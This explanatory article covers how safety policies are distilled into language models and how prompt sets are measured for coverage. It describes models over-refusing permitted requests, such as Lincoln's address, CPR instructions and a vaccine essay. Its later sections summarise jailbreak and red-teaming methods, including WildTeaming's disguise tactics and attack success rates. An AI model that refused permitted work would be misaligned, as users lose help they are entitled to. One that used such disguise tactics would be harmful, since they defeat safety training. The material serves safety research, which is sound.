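# Prompt coverage in the distillation of safety policies, and behavior on unfamiliar inputs

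## How a safety policy is distilled, and what the prompts decide

A language model continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, picking one, and repeating. Companies that turn such models into assistants usually write down how they want the assistant to behave, in documents they call specifications, guidelines or constitutions. A policy is any such document, and a clause is one separate rule or principle within it.

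OpenAI's Model Spec is a public example. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes its parts: hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, defaults that they can override, rubrics for grey areas, and a few worked examples near difficult boundaries. In the October 2025 edition of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) notes that an assistant can do harm by following instructions, but says the model should still follow them unless a request falls into specific categories that require a refusal or a safe partial answer.

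The simplest way to apply a policy is to put it in the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. Developers usually place it at the top, in a "system prompt" that the user doesn't see. This needs no training, but the policy takes up room in the context, and the model has to process it again in every conversation. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) notes that a model may also miss the instruction that matters when the policy is long.

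Context distillation aims to preserve the behavior that a safety policy produces when the policy is no longer in the model's context. A teacher model answers with the policy in its context, and a student model learns to give the same answers without it. The two often start out as the same model, differing only in whether the policy is in the context.

Training a model on the text of a policy changes what text it predicts, whereas distillation trains it to act as though it had just read the policy. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021), which introduced context distillation, illustrates the difference with a toy example. A model shown the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64 next. A model trained on that list instead will learn to continue a count already under way, but it won't start with 64.

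### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a policy has a privacy clause that forbids helping anyone find out where a private individual lives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the pipeline OpenAI used for GPT-5. The first training stage in that pipeline would handle the clause roughly as follows.

1. The developer chooses prompts, which together form the prompt set. Each prompt carries a safety category, and "Privacy" is one of OpenAI's.
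2. The pipeline attaches that category's policy to the prompt, with an instruction to consult it, and the teacher answers.
3. A judge model that can also read the policy checks the answers, and the unsafe ones drop out.
4. The pipeline deletes the policy text. What remains is the original prompt and the teacher's answer.
5. The student trains on these pairs until it gives such answers to the bare prompts.

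A teacher model generates the answers. Once the developer has chosen a policy, a teacher and a judge, the main decision left is which prompts to give the teacher.

The early work already had to make that choice. Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, using as inputs an even mixture of general pretraining text and questions from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of their evaluations, though human raters preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) then made the source of inputs an explicit part of the method that the developer has to supply. On ten language tasks, scored by overlap with reference answers, the student scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after,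 compared with 43.4 for the teacher, which could read the instructions. Distillation closed about three quarters of the gap, and the student needed about one eleventh as many tokens as the teacher at the time of use.

### What the objective constrains

Write $c$ for the policy, $x$ for a prompt and $\mathcal{D}$ for the prompt set. Let $p_T(\cdot \mid c, x)$ be the teacher's probability distribution over answers when it reads both policy and prompt, and $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ the distribution of a student with weights $\theta$ that reads the prompt alone. Training looks for the weights that minimize

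$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p_T(\cdot \mid c, x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \big) \right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero only when they agree. It splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\left[\log p_T(y \mid c, x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

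The first part doesn't depend on the student, so minimizing the divergence means making the teacher's answers $y$ as probable as possible for the student, which ordinary training on recorded answers does. Filtering changes the target a little, since the student then imitates only the teacher's answers that passed the judge. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer on-policy variant in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. Its objective still averages over a set of training inputs.

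The loss is an average over the training prompts. With 500 prompts, it is the mean of 500 terms, and a prompt outside the set contributes nothing to it. Two students can therefore have the same loss and behave differently on every input the developer left out. Training does change behavior on those inputs, because all of a model's answers come from the same weights, but these changes are a side effect that the loss doesn't measure. The goal is much broader than the loss. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) defines full internalization as equivalent outputs with and without the policy document, and doesn't limit that definition to the queries used in training.

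An experiment by Snell and colleagues shows how a narrow set of inputs can teach a student the wrong cue. They gave each of four classification tasks an index number. The teacher read the full instructions, while the student saw only the index and the text to classify, and had to learn which index meant which task. When each task's training inputs came only from its own kind of text, the student scored 68% with the right index and 61% with the wrong one, because it was largely ignoring the index and recognizing the task by the type of text. When every index came with a mixture of all the texts, the student scored 70% with the right index but only 16% with the wrong one. Testing only with the right index would therefore have hidden how much the choice of training inputs mattered.

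A student's behavior outside the prompt set also depends on its earlier training. *Model Spec Midtraining* reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can generalize to different values, depending on which documents about their policy they trained on beforehand. Pathmanathan and Huang distilled safety reasoning from seven teachers into six students of various sizes and examined the unsafe answers that remained. Compared token by token, the unsafe answers tended to be closer than the safe ones to what the original, undistilled model would have written. The separation was noisy, but it suggests that a student reverts to its original behavior where the distillation hasn't worked. The failures were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one more than half the time.

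### A privacy clause outside its prompts

Suppose the developer distilled the privacy clause on 500 direct questions in English, such as "What is this person's home address?" and "Where does my ex-wife live now?" The student declines all of them much as the teacher did, and the loss is close to zero. That result fits at least two kinds of student, one that has learned not to help people locate private individuals and one that has learned to decline English questions that combine a personal name with words like "address" or "live".

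Suppose a programmer asks for help with a half-finished script that reads a column of names, queries people-search sites and writes a street address next to each name. The request contains no question and names nobody. A teacher with the clause in its prompt has a fair chance of recognizing that it applies, but the keyword student treats the request as an ordinary coding task and completes it. The same student may answer the original question when somebody asks it in Portuguese. Or suppose a user chats for nine turns about an old classmate, her job, her running club and the view from her kitchen in a holiday photo, then asks on the tenth which street has that view, without using any of the words that would have triggered a refusal.

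The keyword student also makes the opposite mistake of refusing harmless requests. For example, it declines to give Abraham Lincoln's home address in Springfield, even though the house is now a museum.

None of these failures is inevitable. Askell and colleagues' models improved on tests of harmful behavior even though none of the fourteen conversations showed an assistant resisting a harmful request, so some transfer clearly happens. But a low training loss is no evidence of transfer to code, Portuguese or the tenth turn of a conversation, so those inputs have to be tested.

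A prompt set can have three kinds of gaps, and each needs different work. First, a clause may have no prompts at all, so the student learns it, if at all, only as a by-product of training on neighboring clauses. Checking the prompts against a list of the policy's clauses will reveal this gap. Second, a clause may have plenty of prompts that all share one format, as in the privacy example. A count by clause shows 500 prompts there, so the developer will find the gap only by also sorting them by language, setting and length of conversation. Third, there are inputs that nobody foresaw and that no checklist includes, such as a request that arrives through a product feature that didn't exist when the developer chose the prompts. OpenAI acknowledges that real usage of its own models has a long tail of situations that appear only at scale, and that no training process can cover them all.

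### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the best-known version of this procedure for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI used it on its o-series models. It starts with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each training conversation, the developers insert the relevant policy text in the system prompt, let the model reason and answer, and then remove the system prompt. A reward model with access to the policy filters the results, and the student trains on the remaining reasoning and answers. Then, in a round of reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and the same reward model scores them.

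Unlike earlier methods, deliberative alignment keeps the reasoning in the training data. In Constitutional AI, for example, a written policy helps to produce the training labels, but its content is never given to the model being trained. In deliberative alignment, the teacher's chain of thought refers to the policy, so the student learns to recall the relevant rule and reason from it. That ought to help on unfamiliar inputs, since a student that can recall the privacy clause may recognize that it covers the address script. OpenAI reports strong generalization to safety scenarios unlike the training data.

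The student still learns to recall the policy only on the prompts in the set. What it learns also depends on the category labels, because the teacher reads only the policy for the prompt's category. If somebody files the address script under hacking, the teacher may reason carefully from the hacking policy and never see the privacy clause. An analysis in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) suggests that writing the policy as a long list of explicit rules pushes a model toward matching requests against the list, which makes it less responsive to harmless prompts and leaves it vulnerable to hazards that the list doesn't name.

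For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues kept the two stages but taught the model a third option besides complying or refusing, which is to give general guidance without the operational detail. The reward in the second stage is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, so an answer that scores zero on either gets no reward.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Nearly all research on whether such training worked reports two measures. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the policy permits, as with Lincoln's address, and researchers usually report it as a share of permitted requests.

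Attack success rate depends on how many attempts a study allows. A study may count single attempts, or it may allow several attempts at each request and count the request as a success if any attempt works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$, the same attack on the same model has a success rate of 1% with one attempt and about 60% with ninety.

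The measured rate of successful attacks also depends on how harm is judged. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) describes a model that was asked for fake news and produced an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that it was false. An evaluator that searches for refusal phrases found none and counted the response as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues ran eight common evaluators on the same responses from two Llama models and got rates ranging from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated the older model as more vulnerable, another rated the newer one as more vulnerable, and a human annotator found little difference between them. Moving the cutoff on a single five-point scale lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Differences within one study are much more informative, provided the evaluator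 and the number of attempts stay the same.

Over-refusal depends more directly on the policy, because the policy determines which requests are permitted. OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behavior required the model to refuse whenever a prompt came too close to seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The revised policy that Yuan and colleagues describe allows a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, so a flat refusal to give one is over-refusal, even though it could have been correct under the earlier policy.

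Either number is easy to perfect alone. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and if the prompt set contained only requests to refuse, blanket refusal would fit every term in the loss. The set therefore also needs harmless prompts, with helpful answers from the teacher. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also varies what the teacher reads, giving it a safety text for harmful requests and a text that encourages helpfulness for benign ones.

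## Measuring how much of a policy a prompt set covers

To find out which clauses have no prompts, a developer first needs a list of clauses. Few policies are written as lists, and one sentence often holds several rules. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) splits "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" into two rules, since a model can follow one and break the other. Conditions and exceptions also need their own entries. Another clause in the paper's collection forbids inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, which makes two prohibitions and two exceptions. The exceptions matter as much as the prohibitions, because a school counselor who wants to spot suicidal pupils should get the model's help. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has no prompt for this clause.

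How far to split a rule is a judgment call. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes policy documents, each about one category of harm, in which every rule is there because some borderline case would have no answer without it. By the same logic, a developer can stop splitting a rule once a further split wouldn't change the answer to any request. Stopping too early inflates the coverage score, because a clause with five demands counts as covered as soon as one prompt tests one of them.

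### Crossing clauses with formats, languages and the rest

The privacy clause in the earlier example had 500 prompts and could still fail on code, on Portuguese and on the tenth turn of a conversation. So the developer has to cross the list of clauses with the ways in which each clause can come up. Take a policy that has 12 clauses after splitting:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | the single rules of the policy | 12 |
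| Format | direct question, code, table to fill in, fiction, document to edit | 5 |
| Language | English, Portuguese, Hindi, Swahili | 4 |
| Conversation | single message, short exchange, long conversation | 3 |
| Intent | one that the clause forbids, one that it permits | 2 |

That makes 12 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 cells. A model can write 1,440 prompts in an afternoon, but one prompt is a small sample of a cell, and every new factor multiplies the number of cells. For example, separating prompts with tools from prompts without tools doubles it to 2,880.

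Some cells can't be filled, such as a single-message version of a rule about users who change their story halfway through a conversation. If these cells are counted, they show up as gaps that no prompt can fill. Software testers remove such combinations before measuring coverage. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 34 of 36 combinations are valid.

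### Covering every pair of values

Software testers faced the same explosion in combinations decades ago, and a popular answer was to test pairs. A pairwise test set includes every pair of values from different factors at least once. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give an example with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. There are eight possible configurations, but four tests cover all twelve pairs. Windows runs once on an Intel processor with IPv4 and once on an AMD processor with IPv6, and Linux runs once on Intel with IPv6 and once on AMD with IPv4.

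In the policy example, pairwise coverage needs at least 12 × 5 = 60 prompts, the product of the two largest factors, because every clause has to appear with every format and each prompt holds only one of each. Sixty prompts are enough if the prompt for clause $i$ ($i = 0, \dots, 11$) and format $j$ ($j = 0, \dots, 4$) has language number $(i+j) \bmod 4$, conversation type $(\lfloor i/4 \rfloor + j) \bmod 3$ and intent $(\lfloor i/4 \rfloor + j) \bmod 2$. This set contains all 239 pairs of values. For less regular cases, tools such as ACTS and PICT construct the combinations automatically.

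The case for testing pairs rests on data about software failures. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a summary by NIST, the US standards institute, of its research since 1999, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues describe, a single value caused about 40% of failures, a pair caused another 30%, and three or fewer factors accounted for almost 90%. NIST warns that testing pairs isn't enough and recommends testing combinations of four to six factors where assurance matters. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) also point out that testing all combinations of $n$ values is as good as testing everything only if no fault needs more than $n$, which nobody can know in advance.

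A distilled student could still fail on a combination of three features when the prompts cover every pair of them. Suppose the 60 prompts include a privacy request as English code, a privacy question in Portuguese, and Portuguese code under the hacking clause. These cover every pair of privacy, code and Portuguese, but no prompt combines all three, and the student may well write the address script when a programmer asks for it in Portuguese. Covering all triples of clause, format and language alone takes 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 prompts.

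*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* expresses this as a score. The 2022 paper writes $D^t$ for the combinations of $t$ values that appear in a data set $D$, and $U^t$ for all the valid ones. Coverage is the share that appears:

$$CC_t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}.$$

The 60-prompt set has $CC_2 = 1$. Its three-way coverage can't exceed 51%, since 60 prompts have room for at most 514 of the 1,006 triples. The same paper defines a second score that compares training data $S$ with the data $T$ that a model meets in use:

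$$SDCC_t = \frac{|D_T^t \setminus D_S^t|}{|D_T^t|}.$$

If a month of real conversations contains 200 different pairs, and 30 of them never occur in the prompt set, the score is 0.15. This is probably the more useful score for a developer with access to usage logs, because users have produced all 30 of the missing pairs. Neither score accounts for factors left out of the grid, such as an attached photograph.

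Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, measured what pairwise selection misses when testing AI models, though they used damaged photographs and misspelled questions rather than policies. They gave four models 1,500 questions about images under 400 combinations of image damage and text errors. Because they ran every combination, they could check what any smaller selection would have found. The two Qwen models passed some questions under every kind of image damage alone and every kind of text error alone, but failed 26–29% of those questions under at least one combination.

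With 25 combinations per question, pairwise selection found 53–57% of these vulnerable Qwen questions, compared with about 43% for random selection. Starting with the most severe combinations found 65–68%, and an order learned from the failures of other models found about 80%. I think this is a reason to treat pairwise coverage as a minimum for a prompt set and to use the remaining prompts for combinations where earlier students failed.

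### POLARIS: from policy text to prompts

Lu and colleagues' system, POLARIS, automatically turns policies into prompts. They gave it 16 policies from nine AI companies, along with the explicit prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents.

A language model first splits the text into single rules and translates each into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about objects and their relations. "Do not compromise the privacy of others" becomes

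$$\forall p\, \forall x\, \forall y\; \big(\mathrm{User}(x) \wedge \mathrm{Person}(y) \wedge \mathrm{Privacy}(p, y)\big) \rightarrow F\big(\mathrm{Compromise}(x, p)\big),$$

where $F$ marks a forbidden act. In words, no user may compromise any person's privacy.

The system then joins all the rules into one graph, with actors and objects as nodes and actions as the links between them. It merges nodes that mean nearly the same thing, such as "client" and "user", and a language model adds links that the policies leave implicit, for instance that a chemistry lab contains precursor chemicals. A random walk of eight steps through the graph, including two to four actions, gives the outline of a violation, which a model turns into a request with a plausible setting. For example, a walk from privacy to medical records to unauthorized access becomes a request from a user who wants a neighbor's medical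 records for a research project without the neighbor's consent. Because a walk can pass through several rules, some requests break two at once.

The whole run produced 28,660 requests for $70.52 in under five hours. A model that checked the logic judged 92% of the translations correct overall, and 78% of those from the worst source.

The logic and the graph improve results only modestly. When Lu and colleagues skipped the logic and asked a model to write harmful requests directly from the policy text, 88.9% of the requests fitted a prohibition, compared with 92.9% for the full system. Removing the graph lowered average coverage of ten existing benchmarks from 60% to 55% by their strictest measure, and from 95% to 93% by their loosest. A developer could probably get most of the benefit with a good checklist and an ordinary generator.

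### Clause coverage and semantic coverage

POLARIS comes with two kinds of score. Clause coverage is the share of rules $R$ for which the prompt set $D$ contains at least one violating request:

$$C_{\text{clause}}(D) = \frac{|\{r \in R : \text{some prompt in } D \text{ violates } r\}|}{|R|}.$$

Semantic coverage compares the prompt set with a reference set of other prompts. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. A reference prompt $b_i$ counts as covered if some prompt $g$ in the set lies within a distance $\tau$ of it. A plain count would reward a developer for covering fifty rewordings of one request, so each reference prompt gets a weight in proportion to its distance $s(b_i)$ from its $k$-th nearest neighbor in the reference set:

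$$C_{\text{sem}}(D, \tau) = \sum_i w_i \, \mathbb{1}\Big[\min_{g \in D} d(b_i, g) \le \tau\Big], \qquad w_i = \frac{s(b_i)}{\sum_j s(b_j)}.$$

In a toy example with $k = 1$, the reference set has five prompts. Four are rewordings of "Where does this person live?", each 0.1 from its nearest neighbor. The fifth is the address script, which is 0.6 from its nearest neighbor. The distances add up to 1.0, so each rewording has a weight of 0.1 and the script has a weight of 0.6. A prompt set that covers only the four rewordings has 80% coverage by plain count and 40% by weight.

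POLARIS scored 100% on clause coverage for all 13 policy sources in the comparison. SORRY-Bench, an older, general collection of requests that a model should refuse, also reached 100% on eight of them. High scores are easy to reach on this measure because it requires only one prompt per clause.

The semantic scores for the same POLARIS prompts vary enormously with the threshold:

| Reference set | $\tau = 0.4$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.6$ |
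|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 96.12% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| HarmBench | 45.15% | 73.91% | 93.21% |
| AirBench | 29.24% | 68.38% | 94.80% |
| SOS-Bench | 8.90% | 54.20% | 94.87% |

SOS-Bench consists of hazardous requests from the sciences, such as chemistry and medicine. A prompt set that touches every clause of the policy covers almost none of SOS-Bench or almost all of it, depending on the threshold $\tau$. The formula doesn't determine which threshold is right. To choose one, a developer could have people read pairs of prompts at various distances and note the distance at which two prompts stop being the same problem under the policy. Without that check, the honest approach is to report the full curve of coverage against $\tau$, and to compare prompt sets only at the same threshold and with the same embedding model.

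The low figure at 0.4 does seem to reflect a real gap. When Lu and colleagues steered the generator toward six scientific fields, without changing the policy, coverage of SOS-Bench rose to 17.11%, 68.90% and 97.78% at the three thresholds. Replacing the generator with a larger model cut coverage at 0.5 to 24.88%. The rules and graph-building method were the same, so the choice of generator alone can change the score substantially.

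Clause coverage can also be overstated, because a finished request may not involve every rule in the walk that produced it. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the walk combined a ban on helping with illegal acts and a ban on extracting content from Mistral's products by unauthorized methods, but the finished request was for instructions on making counterfeit money, which has nothing to do with the Mistral clause. Counting every rule in the walk would still mark that clause as covered, so somebody has to check the finished prompt against it.

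Lu and colleagues built POLARIS to test models, so assessing a training set with it goes beyond its original purpose. It generates only requests meant to break a rule, but a training set also needs requests that the policy permits. It also generates only single messages, which leaves two of the three conversation types in the grid empty.

### Coverage inside the model

Another approach, taken from neural network testing, measures the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this works poorly for language models because almost any change in meaning activates different neurons, even if the change is unrelated to safety. Adding harmless prompts can therefore raise the score.

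Their alternative starts from a small calibration set of harmful prompts. They record the model's internal activity on these prompts and extract the main directions along which it varies. They then score each test prompt by how strongly it activates each direction, and use six measures to summarize how well a test set covers the directions, separately and in combination. Near-duplicates and harmless prompts should not increase measured coverage, and this was largely true in their experiments.

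For a test set of attacks, ignoring harmless prompts is a virtue. For a training set it's a limitation, since half the cells in the grid above are permitted requests. The directions also come from the calibration prompts, so a kind of harm that is missing there may have no direction to measure. (Researchers also use features inside a model to select training examples, which is a different job from scoring a finished set.)

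### Clauses that conflict or leave cases open

All these scores measure coverage of the policy as written, not the quality of the policy itself. If a clause is badly worded, more prompts for it will teach the student the bad wording more thoroughly.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models. It split the published guidelines of three companies into statements, 46 for OpenAI, 49 for Anthropic and 23 for Google, and used a model to write 20 test prompts for each statement. When each company's own model was both the test subject and the judge, adherence was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

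Results for single statements reveal more than these averages. Most models scored badly on OpenAI's statement about preventing imminent harm because they explained how to perform CPR, while the statement asks for a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges applied the wording correctly but missed its purpose. In distillation, a teacher or judge that reads the clause this way would train the student to withhold CPR instructions, and the clause would still count as fully covered.

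Other problems appear only when two clauses apply to the same request. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for these in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a study from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value, and the spread of scores across models measured their disagreement.

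The researchers reasoned that models which learned from a clear policy should agree, so disagreement points to places where the policy is unclear. To test this, they had three models judge the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five broke the Spec in 0.7% of the scenarios where they largely agreed, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. In some of these cases, its rules directly contradicted each other. The Spec requires the model to assume good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous information, so any answer to a request with both a research use and a harmful one can break one rule or the other.

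The judges also disagreed with each other. One flagged 48% of the answers as problematic, while the other two flagged about 36%. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the disagreements came from different readings of the same sentence, such as whether an educational example of a loan-scoring formula needs a disclaimer about financial advice. These disagreements matter for distillation because a judge of this kind decides which of the teacher's answers the student is trained on.

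Disagreement between models won't reveal a mistake they all make. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the researchers read the Spec as permitting it.

The checklist needs entries for pairs of clauses as well as for single clauses. Twelve clauses make 66 pairs, but many of those will never apply to the same request. For the pairs that do, somebody should decide which clause takes precedence before the teacher answers any prompts, and the teacher needs to see both clauses. A pipeline that attaches only the policy for a prompt's category would keep the teacher from seeing the conflict.

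### Whether coverage predicts behavior after training

The evidence here is thin, and most of it comes from neighboring problems.

Measuring how well tests cover written requirements seems to help find faults in programs. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, split programming instructions into single requirements and estimated which ones a set of tests exercised. New tests written to fill the gaps revealed 49% and 57% of the faults on two benchmarks. Tests guided by conventional code coverage, which measures how much of the program runs, revealed 18% and 24%. The difference makes sense because a program that omits a requirement has no code for it, so running every line won't expose the omission. However, finding faults in programs is a different task from training a model to follow a policy.

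In machine learning, *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier finding that a data set with greater combinatorial coverage produced a better model. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) uses similar scores to predict errors, and notes that other researchers have criticized applying combinatorial coverage to deep learning.

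Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on language models in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*. They trained a LLaMA model on each of 53 sets of 10,000 conversations and checked how well eleven existing diversity measures predicted the results on two general chat benchmarks. One measure resembles POLARIS's semantic coverage because it measures how close each example in a large pool is to the nearest training example. Its correlation with performance was 0.77 for LLaMA but 0.08 for a Qwen model trained on 25 sets, which makes it a poor basis for choosing a prompt set.

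Yang and colleagues' measure, NovelSum, did much better, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.90. They designed it after studying the LLaMA results, so the Qwen figure is the fairer test. NovelSum adds up how different each example is from the others, giving the most weight to its close neighbors. It also increases the distances in crowded regions, on the theory that similar-looking examples in dense fields such as mathematics can still teach different things. POLARIS instead gives more weight to isolated prompts, so NovelSum's success isn't evidence for POLARIS's score. The two choices may both be right for their purposes, since general chat ability depends on common requests and safety failures often come from rare ones.

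The closest evidence from distillation itself is the index experiment by Snell and colleagues. Its narrow training set contained 4 of the 16 possible pairs of index and text type, and its mixed set contained all 16. The student learned to rely on the index only when trained on the mixed set, so pairwise coverage mattered there. However, this was one experiment with two factors and no safety policy.

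None of these studies varied the clause coverage or pairwise coverage of a safety prompt set and then measured the student's behavior on prompts outside that set. An experiment that wouldn't be hard to run would keep the policy, the teacher and the number of prompts the same, but train one student on prompts concentrated in a few cells and another on prompts spread across all the pairs. It would then test both students on combinations absent from both training sets.

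## Generating broad and targeted prompt sets

A grid of clauses, formats and languages shows a developer which prompts are missing, but someone still has to write them. Most published methods for writing prompts come from red teaming, which looks for prompts that make the current model misbehave. A prompt set for distillation also needs harmless requests and harmful ones that the model already declines, so a developer who borrows these methods has to check which prompts the methods discard.

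### Collecting prompts and tactics from real users

Chat logs are the obvious place to start because real people have already written the prompts. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) took two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept the single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. They gave those prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that it answered harmfully.

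Logs contain only what people asked of past products, and a prompt is included only if the moderation tool recognizes a harm. The tool would probably miss a polite request to find the street where an old classmate lives. Existing datasets also cover harms unevenly. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) sorted six of them by type of harm in *TRIDENT* and found that most of the prompts fell into a few categories, such as violent crime, non-violent crime and sexual content.

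Jiang and colleagues separated what people asked for in the logs from how they disguised it. They read about 200 of the prompts and listed 35 jailbreak tactics, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safety training. They then used GPT-4 to extract the plain request from each remaining prompt and name the tactics, including any not on the list. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics, which clustered into 5,688 distinct ones, such as opening with a content warning or passing the harm off as humor.

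To make a new prompt, WildTeaming takes a plain harmful request, draws a few tactics at random and has a model rewrite the request with them. Two classifiers discard rewrites that are off-topic or no longer harmful. Against GPT-4, this method found a working attack for 80% of the test requests, about the same as the 79% for PAIR, an older method in which a model keeps revising one attack. The difference was larger when Jiang and colleagues looked for several distinct attacks on each request. Averaged over targets of one to five distinct attacks, the success rate was 60% for WildTeaming and 45% for PAIR.

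*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) points out that WildTeaming combines requests and tactics at random, without using what worked before. This wastes attempts when the aim is to break a model, but it may be an advantage when building a training set, because no single effective tactic can dominate the prompts.

The team used this method to build WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 prompts with answers. It has 50,050 direct harmful requests, 50,050 harmless ones that resemble them, 82,728 disguised harmful requests, and 78,706 prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful.

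### Working down a tree of topics and people

A developer without logs can start from a list of harms and have a model generate prompts from it. Wu and colleagues' pipeline begins with the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels unsafe text. A language model writes scenarios for each category, then invents people who might appear in them, giving each an occupation, personality and life history. It also invents people connected to the first ones. For example, after creating a manipulative hacker, it adds a reclusive developer who builds phishing tools. Finally, the model plays each person and writes the request that person would make.

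The personas are meant to vary both the wording and the purpose of the prompts. For the privacy clause, a debt collector, a jealous ex-husband and a fan of a minor singer all want an address, but they would ask for it differently.

Llama Guard then removed requests it classified as safe, and a second filter removed those that shared too many phrases with earlier ones. This left 26,311 prompts, spread more evenly over 100 kinds of malicious intent than those in the six older datasets. Wu and colleagues made a second version, TRIDENT-Edge, by rewriting requests with six known jailbreak methods and keeping only the rewrites that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini wrote the safe answers. The method is cheap to run because the generator has only 8 billion parameters, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such a small model limits the variety and quality of the prompts.

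*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) uses a similar tree, from topic to subtopic to intent to a request by a particular persona, and adds controls for style, paraphrase and length. Without a length control, the generator tended to write short prompts, so the researchers drew a target length for each prompt from one of four ranges.

A tree covers only the branches that a person or model added to it. Its prompts also tend to share one format. Unless the developer makes format a level of the tree, the generator will write many versions of the jealous ex-husband's question before it writes a prompt in another format, such as a half-finished script.

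### Writing prompts from the policy

Developers can also generate prompts from the policy itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to train separate classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful ones. The model itself doesn't change.

The constitution for Anthropic's classifiers lists harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A model trained to be helpful, but not trained to refuse, writes queries for every category and answers them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The pipeline then creates variants of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt, applying jailbreak techniques, and combining these changes. A further model writes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, including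 long and multi-turn attacks. To keep the classifiers from blocking ordinary use, Anthropic added harmless material from contractors rather than from its customers' conversations.

This approach has the advantage that every prompt comes with its clause attached, and when the policy changes, the developer can edit the text and generate again. POLARIS's walks through a graph of rules have the same advantage. The likely weakness is that the prompts repeat the policy's wording. A model that has just read "do not help locate private individuals" will tend to write prompts that use those words, and a student can learn the words instead of the clause. The translations and paraphrases vary the wording, but they preserve the meaning of the original query, so they can't add a situation that the first step missed.

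### Searching for prompts that work

The methods so far don't use the target model's responses, except occasionally for filtering. Search methods generate a prompt and use the target's answer to choose the next one.

The simplest search trains a generator by reinforcement learning and rewards it whenever the target answers harmfully. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, explain why this goes wrong. A repeated success earns as much as a new one, so once the generator has found a few prompts that work, it has no reason to look for others. They changed the reward to

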